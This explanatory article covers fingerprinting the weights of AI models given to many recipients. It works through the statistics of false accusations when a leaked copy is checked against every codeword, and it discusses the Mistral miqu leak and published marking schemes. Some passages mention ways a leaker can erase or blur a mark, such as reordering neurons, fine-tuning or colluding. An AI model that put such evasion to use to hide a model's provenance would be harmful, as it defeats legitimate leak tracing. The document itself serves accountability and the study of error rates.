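# False accusations when leaked model weights are checked against many recipients' fingerprints

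## How a leaked model is matched to a recipient

AI developers sometimes give outside parties a model as a file, and some of these files leak onto the internet. To trace a leak, a developer can make a small, unique change, called a mark or fingerprint, to each recipient's copy before sending it. When a leaked copy turns up, the developer reads its mark and looks for the recipient whose mark matches.

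The fingerprint read from a leaked model is often imperfect. Whoever leaked the file may have altered it first, by accident or on purpose, so the developer has to accept an approximate match, and an innocent recipient's fingerprint can match approximately by chance. Each recipient on the list adds another chance of a false match. The statistics of such chance matches predate large AI models, and much of the work on marking weights borrows from research on tracing pirated multimedia files.

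### What weights are and who receives them

A neural network turns input into output by multiplying and adding numbers, and its weights are the numbers set during training. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, modify it and pass it on without the developer's help. A customer who only sends prompts to the developer's servers and gets answers back, through an application programming interface (API), doesn't have the weights and so can't leak them.

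Developers have commercial reasons to share a model's weights. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, describe companies that run a licensed model on their own hardware to keep sensitive data in-house. This has become easier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word), and it runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card. Developers also give weights to researchers and early testers. Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and Liu and colleagues say it was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days.

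A provider that issues a new mark for every user, distribution channel and licence change may need hundreds or thousands of marks for one base model, according to *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

### From codeword to accusation

The developer first assigns each recipient a codeword, which is a string of bits (binary digits, 0 or 1) or of symbols from a larger alphabet, and keeps the codewords on a private list. Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar (2018) describe *DeepMarks* as the first method for fingerprinting neural networks user by user. It offers two ways to assign codewords. The simpler version gives every user a direction at right angles to all the others, which keeps users as distinguishable as possible but caps their number at the length of the codeword. The other version allows far more users for the same length by letting codewords overlap, so two recipients' codewords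 agree in part by design. Liu and colleagues draw codewords at random and discard duplicates.

Next the developer embeds the codeword in the recipient's copy. Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar did this by training the model further, with an added penalty that pulled certain averages of the weights towards the recipient's pattern. This requires a separate training run for each recipient, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

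*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to mark copies of a model without training. Reordering the neurons inside a layer doesn't change the model's output if the weights connected to them are reordered to match. The developer prepares 256 orderings for each block of the network, and one byte (eight bits) of the recipient's codeword selects which one to use. A model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers carries 64 bytes, or two bytes a layer, and marking a copy takes 3.5 seconds.

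Liu and colleagues mark mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. They train a set of small weight adjustments once, with one adjustment for each possible symbol at each position of the codeword. To make a new licensee's copy, they add the adjustments for that licensee's codeword to the base model. A secret trigger phrase in the prompt makes the router pick an expert that represents the symbol at one position.

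After a leak, the developer has to get access to the suspect model. Sometimes it is on a public site. Otherwise the developer may be able to get the file through a court order or a grey-market purchase. If somebody is running the model behind an API, the developer may have only its answers to work with.

White-box reading means reading the mark from the weights. Fernandez and colleagues take the original model, apply each of the 256 orderings to a block in turn, and measure how far the result is from the same block of the leaked file. The closest ordering gives the byte. This method needs the unmarked original, whereas the DeepMarks reader needs only the leaked weights and a secret matrix. Liu and colleagues can either check which experts the router picks under each trigger or estimate directly from the weights which adjustments were added to the base model. Both methods named the right licensee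 for every intact copy, with up to 10,000 licensees on the list.

Black-box reading identifies the recipient from the model's answers to secret prompts, called triggers. *Prompt2Fingerprint* uses the simplest design, in which a trigger draws out a preset reply such as the user's ID. *BlackCATT* (2026) describes a more gradual procedure for federated learning, where many data-owners train a model together and each holds a copy. The accuser gives the suspect model one set of triggers shared by all the data-owners. Each data-owner's copy has its own assigned answers, so every reply raises or lowers every data-owner's running score.

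A model's replies carry less information than its weights. Liu and colleagues recovered 234 of 240 codewords in full from the text of the replies alone, using 128 queries per copy. With twice as many queries and access to the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token, they recovered 239. Nobody had tampered with those copies, so a reading can contain errors even without an adversary.

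Ordinary use also alters a model's weights. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, usually to fit it to a particular task. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Pruning sets weights that seem to matter little to zero. Recipients do all three for legitimate reasons, and all three disturb the weights that carry the fingerprint, by amounts that vary considerably between fingerprinting schemes.

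Because the reading may contain errors, the developer does not look for an exact copy of it on the list. Every recipient gets a score instead, a number that expresses how well the reading agrees with that recipient's codeword. The simplest score counts agreeing positions. If the reading is *r* and recipient *j* has codeword *c*ⱼ, then

$$S_j = \text{the number of positions } i \text{ at which } r_i = c_{j,i}.$$

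Suppose the codewords have eight bits and the reading is 10110110. A recipient with codeword 10110010 scores 7, since only the sixth bit differs. Another recipient, with codeword 00101110, scores 5. The first is the stronger suspect. The second had nothing to do with the leak but still matches in more than half the positions, which is not unusual when each bit is chosen at random.

In the last step, the developer accuses any recipient whose score reaches a threshold fixed in advance. Fernandez and colleagues apply the same rule to errors instead of scores, counting errors against every identifier on the list and reporting a match if the count is low enough. A false match occurs when an innocent recipient's score reaches the threshold, and a miss occurs when the true source's score does not. In 2018, Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar included few missed detections and a very low probability of accusing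 an innocent user among their requirements.

A developer could also do without a threshold and name whoever scores highest, but that rule always produces a name, however poor the evidence. A developer could instead abstain, which means naming nobody when the evidence is too weak or too evenly spread. In their experiments on colluders (recipients who combine their copies to blur the marks), Liu and colleagues abstain when different groups of licensees would explain the reading equally well.

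### "Is this our model?" and "Whose copy is it?"

A developer who finds a suspicious file has to establish whether it derives from the developer's model at all and, if so, which recipient's copy it derives from. These questions are easy to confuse because the same research papers often deal with both.

A developer can show that it owns a leaked model by using one mark common to all copies, or traits that the model acquired in training without anybody planning them. Some researchers call those traits fingerprints too. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, reserves "model fingerprinting" for matching a model by its intrinsic parameters, representations or behaviour. One method it covers, HuRef, computes features of the weights that stay the same when the weights are reordered, which helps identify a model even if a thief has shuffled its neurons. HuRef can't show which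 recipient's copy leaked, because all the copies share those features.

Fernandez and colleagues concede that a recipient who knows their method can erase the codeword by reordering the neurons again, without harming the model. The developer would then know that the file is an unauthorized copy but not who leaked it. Liu and colleagues argue for marking copies individually because proof of ownership shows that an infringement took place but not which licensee is responsible.

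Mistaking an unmarked model for a marked one is more dangerous than the reverse. A program that searches for the best-fitting codeword will return one even when the suspect model comes from another company and contains no mark. Liu and colleagues therefore add a check to their black-box reading, building a model that carries the recovered codeword and testing whether it predicts the suspect's answers better than the unmarked base model does. In their trials, every marked copy passed and none of the unmarked base models did. The check helps identify models that carry no mark, but it provides little evidence that the recovered codeword is the right one.

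Confirming that a leaked model belongs to the developer does not guarantee that the copy came from a recipient. Somebody may have stolen the file from the developer's servers before any recipient's fingerprint was added. In that case no recipient is the source, but a procedure that can only choose among recipients cannot report this.

The developer can establish ownership by comparing the suspect model with one other model, however many parties received copies. Identifying whose copy it is requires a comparison with every codeword issued. The chance that some innocent recipient matches therefore grows with the number of recipients, almost in proportion while that chance is small.

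### The Mistral leak of January 2024

A well-known leak shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell what a mark contributed. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on or about January 28, 2024. A link appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. The model did very well on common tests, and people guessed that it came from the French company Mistral.

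Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak in a post on X that Dataconomy reproduced with the date January 31. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and described the file as "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". The quantization is also visible in the file list of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, which has three versions of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes, with labels that indicate roughly two, four and five bits per weight. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights would fill about 140 gigabytes. It is unclear from Mensch's wording whether Mistral or the customer quantized the model.

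Mensch did not explain how Mistral identified the employee, and neither VentureBeat's report nor The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* gives an account of it. He mentioned the watermark only in a parenthesis and did not say that it differed from one customer to the next. If every customer's copy had the same watermark, it would have shown only that the model was Mistral's. The company may well have had an easier way to find the employee. Mensch wrote that Mistral had built the model to start work quickly with a few selected customers, so a few phone calls might have been enough. The episode is decent evidence that companies put marks in weights they share and that early-access copies leak, but it does not establish that a mark identified the employee.

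### A running example: 1,000 recipients, 64 bits

Suppose a developer sends a model to 1,000 recipients and assigns each a 64-bit codeword, with every bit decided by a fair coin toss. When a leaked copy turns up, the developer reads 64 bits from it and scores each recipient from 0 to 64 by counting the bits that match their codeword.

Sixty-four bits is a plausible fingerprint length. Liu and colleagues' standard configuration has 16 positions with four possible symbols each, equivalent to 32 bits, while Fernandez and colleagues use 64-byte marks, or 512 bits. Treating the bits as independent coin tosses is a simplification, since some real schemes make certain symbols more common than others or let codewords overlap on purpose.

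Sixty-four bits allow 2⁶⁴ codewords, about 18 billion billion, so the chance that any two of the 1,000 recipients get the same one is roughly 3 in 100 trillion. If the leaked copy is intact and the reading is perfect, the source scores 64. An innocent recipient has a 50 percent chance of matching each bit, so innocent recipients score 32 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and about 97 percent of them score between 24 and 40. This spread of innocent recipients' scores is the chance distribution. The source's score is so far above it that the developer could require all 64 bits to match, with little risk of accusing any of the 999 others.

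If damage to the mark makes 14 of the 64 bits come out wrong, the source scores 50, and a developer who requires 64 will miss it. If the mark is gone and the reading is random, the source can expect to score about 32, like everybody else. To catch the source of a damaged copy, the developer has to lower the threshold, for instance to 50. This makes a false accusation more likely, because the lower threshold also applies to the 999 innocent recipients, each of whom has a separate chance of reaching it.

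## Three false-match rates: per comparison, per leak and per programme

With the threshold at 50 out of 64 bits, any one innocent recipient in the running example has a chance of about 3.5 in a million of reaching it. This is the per-comparison false-match rate, written ε (epsilon): the probability that a given recipient who had nothing to do with a leaked copy scores at or above the threshold. When the codewords come from fair coin tosses, ε is the probability of getting at least 50 heads in 64 tosses:

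$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{k=50}^{64}\binom{64}{k} \approx 3.5\times 10^{-6}.$$

The developer compares the leaked copy with every recipient on the list, so the per-comparison rate, ε, understates the risk of accusing somebody wrongly. The per-leak false-match rate, η (eta), is the probability that at least one innocent recipient reaches the threshold when the developer checks one leaked copy against the whole list. A developer who searches for leaks will check many suspect models, so the useful figure for the whole programme is the expected number of false accusations, the average number of times an innocent recipient reaches the threshold over all the checks. Papers use "false-positive rate" for both ε and η, although η can be thousands of times larger.

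### From one recipient to the whole list

Suppose that one of N recipients leaked the copy, which leaves N − 1 innocent ones. Each of them stays below the threshold with probability 1 − ε. If the comparisons are independent, meaning that one innocent recipient's score carries no information about another's, then all N − 1 stay below it with probability (1 − ε)^(N−1). In every other case at least one innocent recipient matches, so

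$$\eta = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^{N-1}.$$

If a leak is off-list, meaning it came from none of the recipients' copies, all N recipients are innocent and the exponent is N. This makes almost no difference when the list is long.

Independence is a reasonable assumption in the running example, because separate coin tosses produced each codeword. It fails for schemes that let codewords overlap by design. A weaker result, the union bound, holds either way:

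$$\eta \le (N-1)\,\varepsilon.$$

The probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, since the sum counts an outcome twice if two recipients match and three times if three do. If some recipients have a higher ε than others, the developer adds up the individual values instead. The quantity (N − 1)ε is also the expected number of innocent recipients who match one leaked copy, so it can be larger than 1.

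| ε | Recipients (N) | η, if comparisons are independent | Expected innocent matches, (N − 1)ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 9.4% | 0.099 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0099% | 0.000099 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0998% | 0.000999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.99% | 0.009999 |

With a false-match rate of one in a thousand per comparison, a developer who checks a leak against 1,000 recipients is more likely than not to accuse somebody innocent. At one in a million, the same list gives a false match for about one leak in a thousand.

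While (N − 1)ε is below about 0.1, doubling the number of recipients roughly doubles η, and the union bound overestimates it by no more than about 5 percent. Growth then slows. At ε = 0.001, η reaches 50 percent with 693 innocent recipients and 95 percent with about 3,000. Beyond that η can hardly rise, because a probability can't exceed 1, but the harm keeps growing. Going from 1,000 recipients to 10,000 raises η from 63 percent to nearly 100 percent, but it raises the average number of innocent parties accused over one leak from one to ten.

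Small changes to the threshold have large effects on ε. In the running example, a threshold of 50 gives an η of about 0.35 percent. If the developer lowers the threshold to 45 to catch a source whose mark is more damaged, ε rises to about 0.0008. A typical innocent recipient still scores only 32, but η, the chance that at least one of the 999 innocent recipients reaches the threshold, rises to 54 percent.

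### Scanning many suspect models

If a developer compares M suspect models with N recipients, and none of the models came from any of them, the expected number of false matches is

$$M \times N \times \varepsilon.$$

With 1,000 models, 1,000 recipients and a per-comparison false-match rate ε of one in a million, the expected number of false matches over the programme is one. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 63 percent, and the chance of two or more is about 26 percent. With the running example's threshold of 50, the developer should expect three or four false matches.

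The expected number of false matches is the same whether or not the comparisons are independent, but how the matches are spread depends on it. Many public models are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models and may give similar readings, so an innocent recipient who happens to match one of them could also match the related models. The developer might go years without a false match and then get a dozen against the same company. Those matches would look like strong evidence even though they all came from one coincidence.

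M has to include every model the developer compared with the list, including those that matched nobody. A developer who scans 1,000 models and reports the single match as if it were the only check understates the number of comparisons a thousandfold. The developer can compensate for more comparisons by setting a smaller ε, but will then miss more true sources.

### Measurements on marked text and images

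Most published work on how false detections increase with the number of users is about marks in a model's outputs rather than its weights. The same arithmetic applies to weights, because the accuser still compares one reading with many codewords. However, the rates measured for outputs don't apply to weights, since they depend on how the mark works and how the text or image has been altered.

The closest case to leaked weights is in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), where each recipient gets an image-generating model with its own signature and the developer reads the signature from the images. The thesis gives the same growth formula, with N as the exponent because it concerns images that came from none of the models. It also solves the formula for the threshold that gives a tolerable false-match rate across the whole list. That works only if the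 bits read from unmarked images behave like independent fair coin tosses, which a developer has to check. A survey, *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), also gives an equation in which the probability of false attribution rises with the number of users.

Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, measured the growth in text. In the main scheme they studied, a user's secret key and the preceding tokens generate a random number for each possible next token, and the model favours tokens with high numbers. Somebody who holds the key can regenerate the numbers and check whether the text contains too many high ones. The baseline method does this for every user's key and declares the text marked if the highest score reaches the threshold. For N keys and a text of T tokens, Fu and Russell prove that the chance of wrongly flagging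 unmarked text is at most

$$1-(1-x)^{N}, \qquad x = e^{\,T\,(1-\tau(1-1/e))},$$

where τ is the threshold on the average score per token. This is the growth formula with x, an upper limit on the error for a single key, in place of ε. Provided that τ is above about 1.58, x shrinks as the text gets longer, so a longer text can make up for a longer list of users.

The experiment used 1,000 texts from a 7-billion-weight language model, some marked and some not. Half were used to choose thresholds and half to measure errors. The experiment also tested a vocabulary-based scheme, which divides the possible tokens into groups and favours the group that encodes the user's message. The proposed remedy was a two-part mark. Half the tokens carry a mark common to all users, the other half carry the user's key, and the checker requires high scores on both.

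| User keys | One mark per user | Vocabulary-based mark | Two-part mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.8% | 6.5% | 17.3% |
| 100 | 23.3% | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| 500 | 25.8% | 13.0% | 10.3% |
| 1,000 | 28.9% | 14.7% | 14.1% |
| 2,000 | 29.5% | 14.1% | 9.5% |

The rates for both single-mark schemes rise with the number of keys, but much more slowly than under the formula. With a fixed threshold and independent scores, a rate of 17.8 percent at 20 keys would become about 62 percent at 100 keys and practically 100 percent at 2,000. The gap arises mainly because Fu and Russell chose new thresholds for each number of keys, so a longer list could lead to a stricter threshold, with fewer false matches but more errors of other kinds. The share of texts for which the first scheme got everything right, including the user, fell from 82 to 72 percent. The absolute rates are averages over mixtures that include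 some with almost only marked text, where the most accurate threshold flags nearly everything. The direction of the trend is therefore a better guide than the absolute rates to what a careful accuser would see.

The two-part mark's false-positive rate shows no upward trend, because checking for the common mark takes only one comparison however many users there are. A developer tracing leaked weights could similarly confirm that a suspect model is its own before comparing it with any recipient's codeword. This would protect recipients from false accusations when the suspect model is unrelated to the developer's, but not when another recipient leaked it, because a common mark doesn't show whose copy leaked. The two-part mark also left fewer tokens for the user's key, and its overall accuracy was lower than the single mark's at every list size.

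Other experiments show almost no growth. In *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (2024), the false detection rate for images stayed close to zero as the number of users went from 10 to 1,000,000. This is compatible with the formula if ε is small enough. If the developer in the running example required 58 matching bits instead of 50, ε would be about 4.5 in a trillion, and η would be only about 4.5 in a million even with a million recipients. Adding users did make detection worse in the image experiment for the 1 percent of users whose marks performed worst.

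*The Stable Signature* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a test on 100,000 images from 1,000 differently marked models, with extra signatures added to bring the list to 100,000 users. The method traced 98 percent of unmodified images to the right user and never named a wrong one. Its high threshold, chosen to avoid flagging unmarked images, also made false accusations unlikely.

A quoted rate can be hard to interpret without knowing how many comparisons it covers. *Spread them Apart* (Pautov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) marks images with 100 bits per user, tests with 10,000 keys and gives a false-positive rate of one in a million. It attributes an image to a user if at most 25 bits disagree, or if at least 75 do, to catch anyone who has flipped the whole mark. For a single user, this happens by chance about 0.56 times in a million, so the quoted rate is ε, the rate per comparison. For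 10,000 users, the paper's union bound limits the chance of attributing an unmarked image to someone to about 0.56 percent, or one in 180. An extended version of the method reads three marks per user from each image, which triples the bound. A developer who tries several ways of reading a damaged file and keeps the best result also makes several comparisons per recipient.

### A check from face recognition

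Police and border agencies have searched long lists for approximate matches for years, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the software they use. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, describe searches of a database with photographs of up to 12 million people. In about 331,000 of the searches, the person in the photograph wasn't in the database, so any match was false. The share of these searches that returned at least one match at or above the threshold corresponds to η. NIST separately measures the average number of false matches per search, which corresponds to Nε.

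NIST uses the same growth formula as above for software that compares the photograph with each entry separately. Grother and colleagues also work backwards from a threshold that lets 1 in 400 of these searches produce a false match at 12 million entries. This rate implies 828 false matches in almost 4 trillion comparisons, or an ε of about one in 5 billion. A list that long needs a very small ε to keep η even moderate.

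NIST's main comparisons keep the false-positive rate fixed by raising the threshold as the database grows, so a larger database leads to more missed matches. These usually increased slowly, but at the strictest setting, one false positive per 1,000 searches, they increased faster once the database had passed 3 million people. At that setting, the two best programs would miss 3 to 5 percent of the people they should have found in a database of 12 million.

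The simple formula doesn't hold for some of the software. NIST notes that an important subset of the programs adjusts scores to keep the false-positive rate constant as the database grows. The drawback is that the true match's score then depends on who else is in the database.

It also fails when some entries resemble one another. NIST (2019) observes that larger databases tend to produce higher scores because they contain more people who look alike. Grother and colleagues tested the extreme case, twins, by running 1,066 searches with photographs of people whose identical twin was in the database. Nearly all the searches returned the twin as the best match, often with a score above even strict thresholds. A correct match may also be counted as false because the database lists the same person under two names. A list of model recipients could have the same defect if one company received copies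 through two subsidiaries.

Codewords can also have near-twins. The running example's 1,000 recipients form 499,500 pairs, and each pair has a 3.5 in a million chance of agreeing in at least 50 of the 64 bits, so the developer should expect one or two such pairs on the list. If one member of a pair leaks an intact copy, the other is certain to reach the threshold. The η of 0.35 percent for intact leaks is therefore an average over all possible sources. The chance of a false match is zero for nearly all of them and 100 percent for the three or four with a near-twin. Before sending out any copies, the developer can compare the codewords with each other and replace any near-twins.

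## Multiple-testing corrections and what they cost

Even when no two recipients have nearly identical fingerprints, an innocent recipient's fingerprint can match a leaked copy by chance. To keep η, the per-leak false-match rate, below a chosen limit, the developer has to use stricter comparisons as the list of recipients grows. Multiple-testing corrections are rules for how strict to make each comparison.

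### Four procedures for one list

The corrections work on p-values. A recipient's p-value is the probability that an innocent recipient would score at least as high as this one did. A score exactly at the threshold has a p-value of ε, so accusing everyone whose score reaches the threshold is the same as accusing everyone whose p-value is at most ε. The probability that a recipient is innocent is a different quantity, because it also depends on the other evidence.

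Let α be the highest error rate that the developer will tolerate over the whole list. Under the Bonferroni correction, the developer accuses every recipient whose p-value is at most α/N, where N is the number of recipients. If α is one in a thousand and there are 1,000 recipients, the cut-off is one in a million. By the union bound, η can't exceed α, however the scores depend on one another.

The Šidák correction sets the cut-off at 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N), which comes from solving the growth formula. It keeps η at exactly α if the comparisons are independent and p-values can take any value between 0 and 1. In the same example the cut-off is 1.0005 in a million, so the developer gains almost nothing by assuming independence.

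Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the cut-off at each step. The developer compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on, stops at the first p-value above its cut-off, and accuses only the recipients before it. This keeps η at or below α under any dependence and never accuses fewer recipients than Bonferroni. It helps when a list contains many true sources, but a leak rarely has many. In the running example, a score of 50 would meet Holm's cut-off only after the developer had accused 718 other recipients.

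The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the average proportion of accusations that are false, counted as zero when the developer accuses nobody. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *i* for which the *i*th p-value is at most *i*α/N, and accuses the recipients with the first *i* p-values.

| Procedure | Cut-off for the *i*-th smallest p-value | Error held to α | Assumption about dependence |
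|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | α/N | η | None |
| Šidák | 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N) | η | Independent comparisons |
| Holm | α/(N − *i* + 1), stopping at the first failure | η | None |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | *i*α/N, up to the last place that passes | False discovery rate | Independence, or certain kinds of positive dependence |

All of these guarantees need valid p-values. If the developer has the chance distribution wrong, dividing α by N doesn't repair it.

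### Why the false discovery rate protects an accused recipient less

The false discovery rate suits research likely to produce many true findings, such as a screen of thousands of genes whose hits will go through further tests. In such a screen, a few false leads among a hundred good ones do little harm. A leaked model usually has at most one source on the list of recipients, and a false lead implicates a company that did nothing wrong.

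If the leak is off-list, every accusation is false, so the proportion of false accusations is 100 percent whenever the developer accuses anybody. The false discovery rate therefore equals η, and the procedure protects innocent recipients as well as Bonferroni does.

The protection weakens once there is a true source. If the source's p-value is practically zero, it ranks first and the highest-scoring innocent recipient ranks second. The cut-off for that recipient is then 2α/N instead of α/N, which roughly doubles η. At the common research setting of α = 5 percent, η is nearly 10 percent. The procedure still meets its standard, because when the developer accuses one innocent recipient along with the source, only half of the accusations are false.

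When there is only one source, the developer gains very little by using Benjamini–Hochberg instead of Bonferroni. Bonferroni misses a source whose p-value is slightly above α/N. Benjamini–Hochberg catches that source only if at least one innocent recipient also has a low enough p-value. So whenever it catches a lone source that Bonferroni misses, it also accuses at least one innocent recipient.

The gap widens if a developer pools many leaks into one analysis. At a false discovery rate of 5 percent, 95 correct accusations allow about five false ones on average, and the correct ones don't reduce the harm to recipients who are wrongly accused. A developer could even loosen the cut-off for everybody by adding test copies of known origin to the batch. For accusations, η is the better target, and the choice between Bonferroni, Šidák and Holm hardly matters.

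### How many of 64 bits must agree

Suppose the developer in the running example wants η to be no more than 0.001, even for an off-list leak. The threshold is the lowest score for which the exact binomial probability that an innocent recipient scores at least that high, multiplied by the number of recipients, is no more than 0.001. The table also gives the miss rate if damage flips each of the true source's bits independently with probability 10 or 20 percent.

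| Recipients | Bits that must agree | η | Miss rate, 10% flips | Miss rate, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0.078% | 0.00025% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 51 | 0.094% | 0.38% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 56 | 0.028% | 19% | 92% |

At a 10 percent flip rate, an average of 6.4 bits are wrong. A source with six wrong bits would score 58 and pass all of these thresholds. Misses occur because the number of wrong bits varies around that average, and with a million recipients, nine wrong bits are enough to miss the source. The damaged copy from the start of the running example has 14 wrong bits and scores 50, one bit short of the threshold for 1,000 recipients.

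The threshold rises slowly. Going from one recipient to 1,000 costs six more agreeing bits, and going from 1,000 to a million costs five more. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sum of independent random quantities strays from its average, shows why. The probability that an innocent recipient matches at least a share *t* of L coin-toss bits, where *t* is above one half, is at most

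$$e^{-2L(t-1/2)^2}.$$

If the developer requires this to be no more than α/N and solves for the length of the codeword, the result is

$$L \ge \frac{\ln(N/\alpha)}{2\,(t-1/2)^2}.$$

The required codeword length grows only with the logarithm of the number of recipients. If the developer accuses at 80 percent agreement and wants η to be at most one in a thousand, 39 bits are enough for one recipient, 77 for 1,000 and 116 for a million. Each thousandfold increase in recipients adds about 38 bits. If each bit has a 10 percent chance of flipping, longer codewords also reduce the miss rate at the same 80 percent threshold, because the share of surviving bits tends to be closer to 90 percent. A developer who can embed more bits can therefore check a long list of recipients without raising the threshold. If the developer has already sent out copies with 64-bit codewords, each increase in the threshold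 lets more damaged copies escape detection.

### Is Bonferroni too conservative?

In the running example, Bonferroni is hardly more conservative than necessary, although researchers often object that it discards true findings to avoid false ones. Šidák's cut-off, which is exact for independent comparisons, gives the same 51-bit threshold. Holm's method also requires 51 bits when there is only one source.

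Dependence between scores could make the true η lower than the union bound. But to lower the threshold from 51 to 50, the developer would have to show that the 1,000 recipients carry no more risk of a false accusation than 282 independent ones. Lowering the threshold would reduce the miss rate from 0.38 to 0.14 percent at 10 percent damage and from 40 to 29 percent at 20 percent damage.

Because scores are whole numbers, the threshold can also be stricter than the limit on η requires. With a million recipients, a threshold of 55 gives an η of 0.18 percent, which is too high, and the next possible threshold, 56, gives 0.028 percent, well under the limit.

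Without the correction, the threshold would be 45. At 10 percent damage, this would remove nearly all the misses, which were already rare, but bring back the 54 percent chance of a false accusation. At 20 percent damage, the correction has a much larger effect on misses, raising the miss rate from 2.2 to 40 percent. Even then, a longer mark is better than a weaker correction, because lowering the threshold to catch more sources also increases every innocent recipient's risk of being accused.

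### How published schemes correct for the number of users

*The Stable Signature* uses the growth formula to set its threshold. For a false-positive rate of one in a million over the whole list, a 48-bit signature must match a user's in at least 41 bits if the list has one user and 44 if it has 1,000. The correction has little effect on tracing intact images, but after cropping, a brightness change and compression together, the share of images traced to the right user among 100,000 fell from 98 to 40 percent. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025), another method for marking images, also tests every user against one threshold and classifies the image as not from the developer's model if no user reaches it.

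Some schemes correct the p-value instead of the threshold. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, check a text against every user's secret key and name the user with the lowest p-value. If that p-value is *p* and there are N users, the corrected value for the best match is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

This is the Šidák correction in another form. In the running example, a best score of 52 has a p-value of about 0.00000023 before correction and about 0.00023 after correction for 1,000 recipients.

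Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues measured how correcting for more users affects tracing. They simulated 1,000 users with 100 texts each, averaging 149 tokens, and lengthened the list with users who had written nothing. They held the false-positive rate for the whole list at one in a million. Under a scheme that favours a secret set of tokens, the share of texts traced to the right user was 69 percent with 10 users, 64 percent with 100, 59 percent with 1,000 and 55 percent with 10,000. Under a scheme based on secret random numbers, the share fell from 61 to 46 percent over the same range. Each tenfold increase in users lowered the share by four or five percentage points, as expected if the evidence needed grows with the logarithm of the number of users. Nobody had edited these texts, so the losses came from short or weakly marked passages.

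### Buying more evidence with thousands of fingerprints

A longer mark can offset the added risk of false accusation from checking a longer list of recipients, provided that the model can hold the mark. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) tested how many fingerprints a model can hold. Their "fingerprint" is a single secret prompt paired with a reply, so one copy's mark consists of many fingerprints. Earlier methods either used prompts of random words, which the host of a leaked model can filter out, or damaged the model after a few hundred pairs.

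Nasery and colleagues use ordinary English sentences as prompts and choose replies that are unusual but sensible. They rank the possible next tokens by the model's probabilities, skip the most likely ones, which together account for 80 percent of the probability, and pick at random among the next three. The model needs only a small adjustment to learn such a reply. During training, they also mix in text from the original model and repeatedly average the new weights with the old. With these methods, they put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its benchmark scores.

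Their proof limits the chance that an unmarked model passes the test by luck. If the developer picks each reply at random from *k* candidates and tries M prompts, the probability of at least *m* matches, for *m* above M/*k*, is at most

$$e^{-\frac{2}{M}\left(m-\frac{M}{k}\right)^2}.$$

With *k* = 3, 60 matches out of 100 prompts limit the probability of a false match to about 7 in 10 million. With 1,000 prompts, 450 matches push the limit below 2 in a trillion, even though more than half of the fingerprints have failed. Correcting for a thousand comparisons raises these limits to about 7 in 10,000 and 2 in a billion, and correcting for a million still leaves the second below 2 in a million. The proof assumes that chance matches on different prompts are independent. The experiment included only 14 unmarked models, so it offers limited support for probabilities this small, but it does suggest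 that a few prompts can be enough, since ten separated marked from unmarked models well.

The abstract claims a lower "false discovery rate", but the proof concerns the false-positive rate, which is the chance of wrongly identifying one unmarked model as marked. The proof does not show that the method controls the false discovery rate in the Benjamini–Hochberg sense, which is the expected proportion of accusations that are false.

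To tell recipients apart, Nasery and colleagues assign each fingerprint to each copy at random with a fixed probability. Each fingerprint found in the suspect model adds a point to every recipient whose copy has it. In their test with 2,048 copies, the probability was 0.243. With 2,048 fingerprints in total, a copy carries about 498 on average and shares about 121 with any other given copy, so the source of a leak with intact fingerprints clearly outscores the other recipients. The proof uses the union bound over all N recipients, and the number of fingerprints needed again grows with log N, but far faster with the number of colluders. The scheme names whoever scores highest, so the guarantee applies only when the suspect model comes from one of the recipients.

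### Tests that nobody counts

A developer who has trouble reading a damaged file may make many more than N comparisons, because each way of reading the file counts separately. If the leaker has reordered the neurons, the developer must guess how to align the file with the original, and each guess produces another reading. The developer may also try different layers or sets of prompts.

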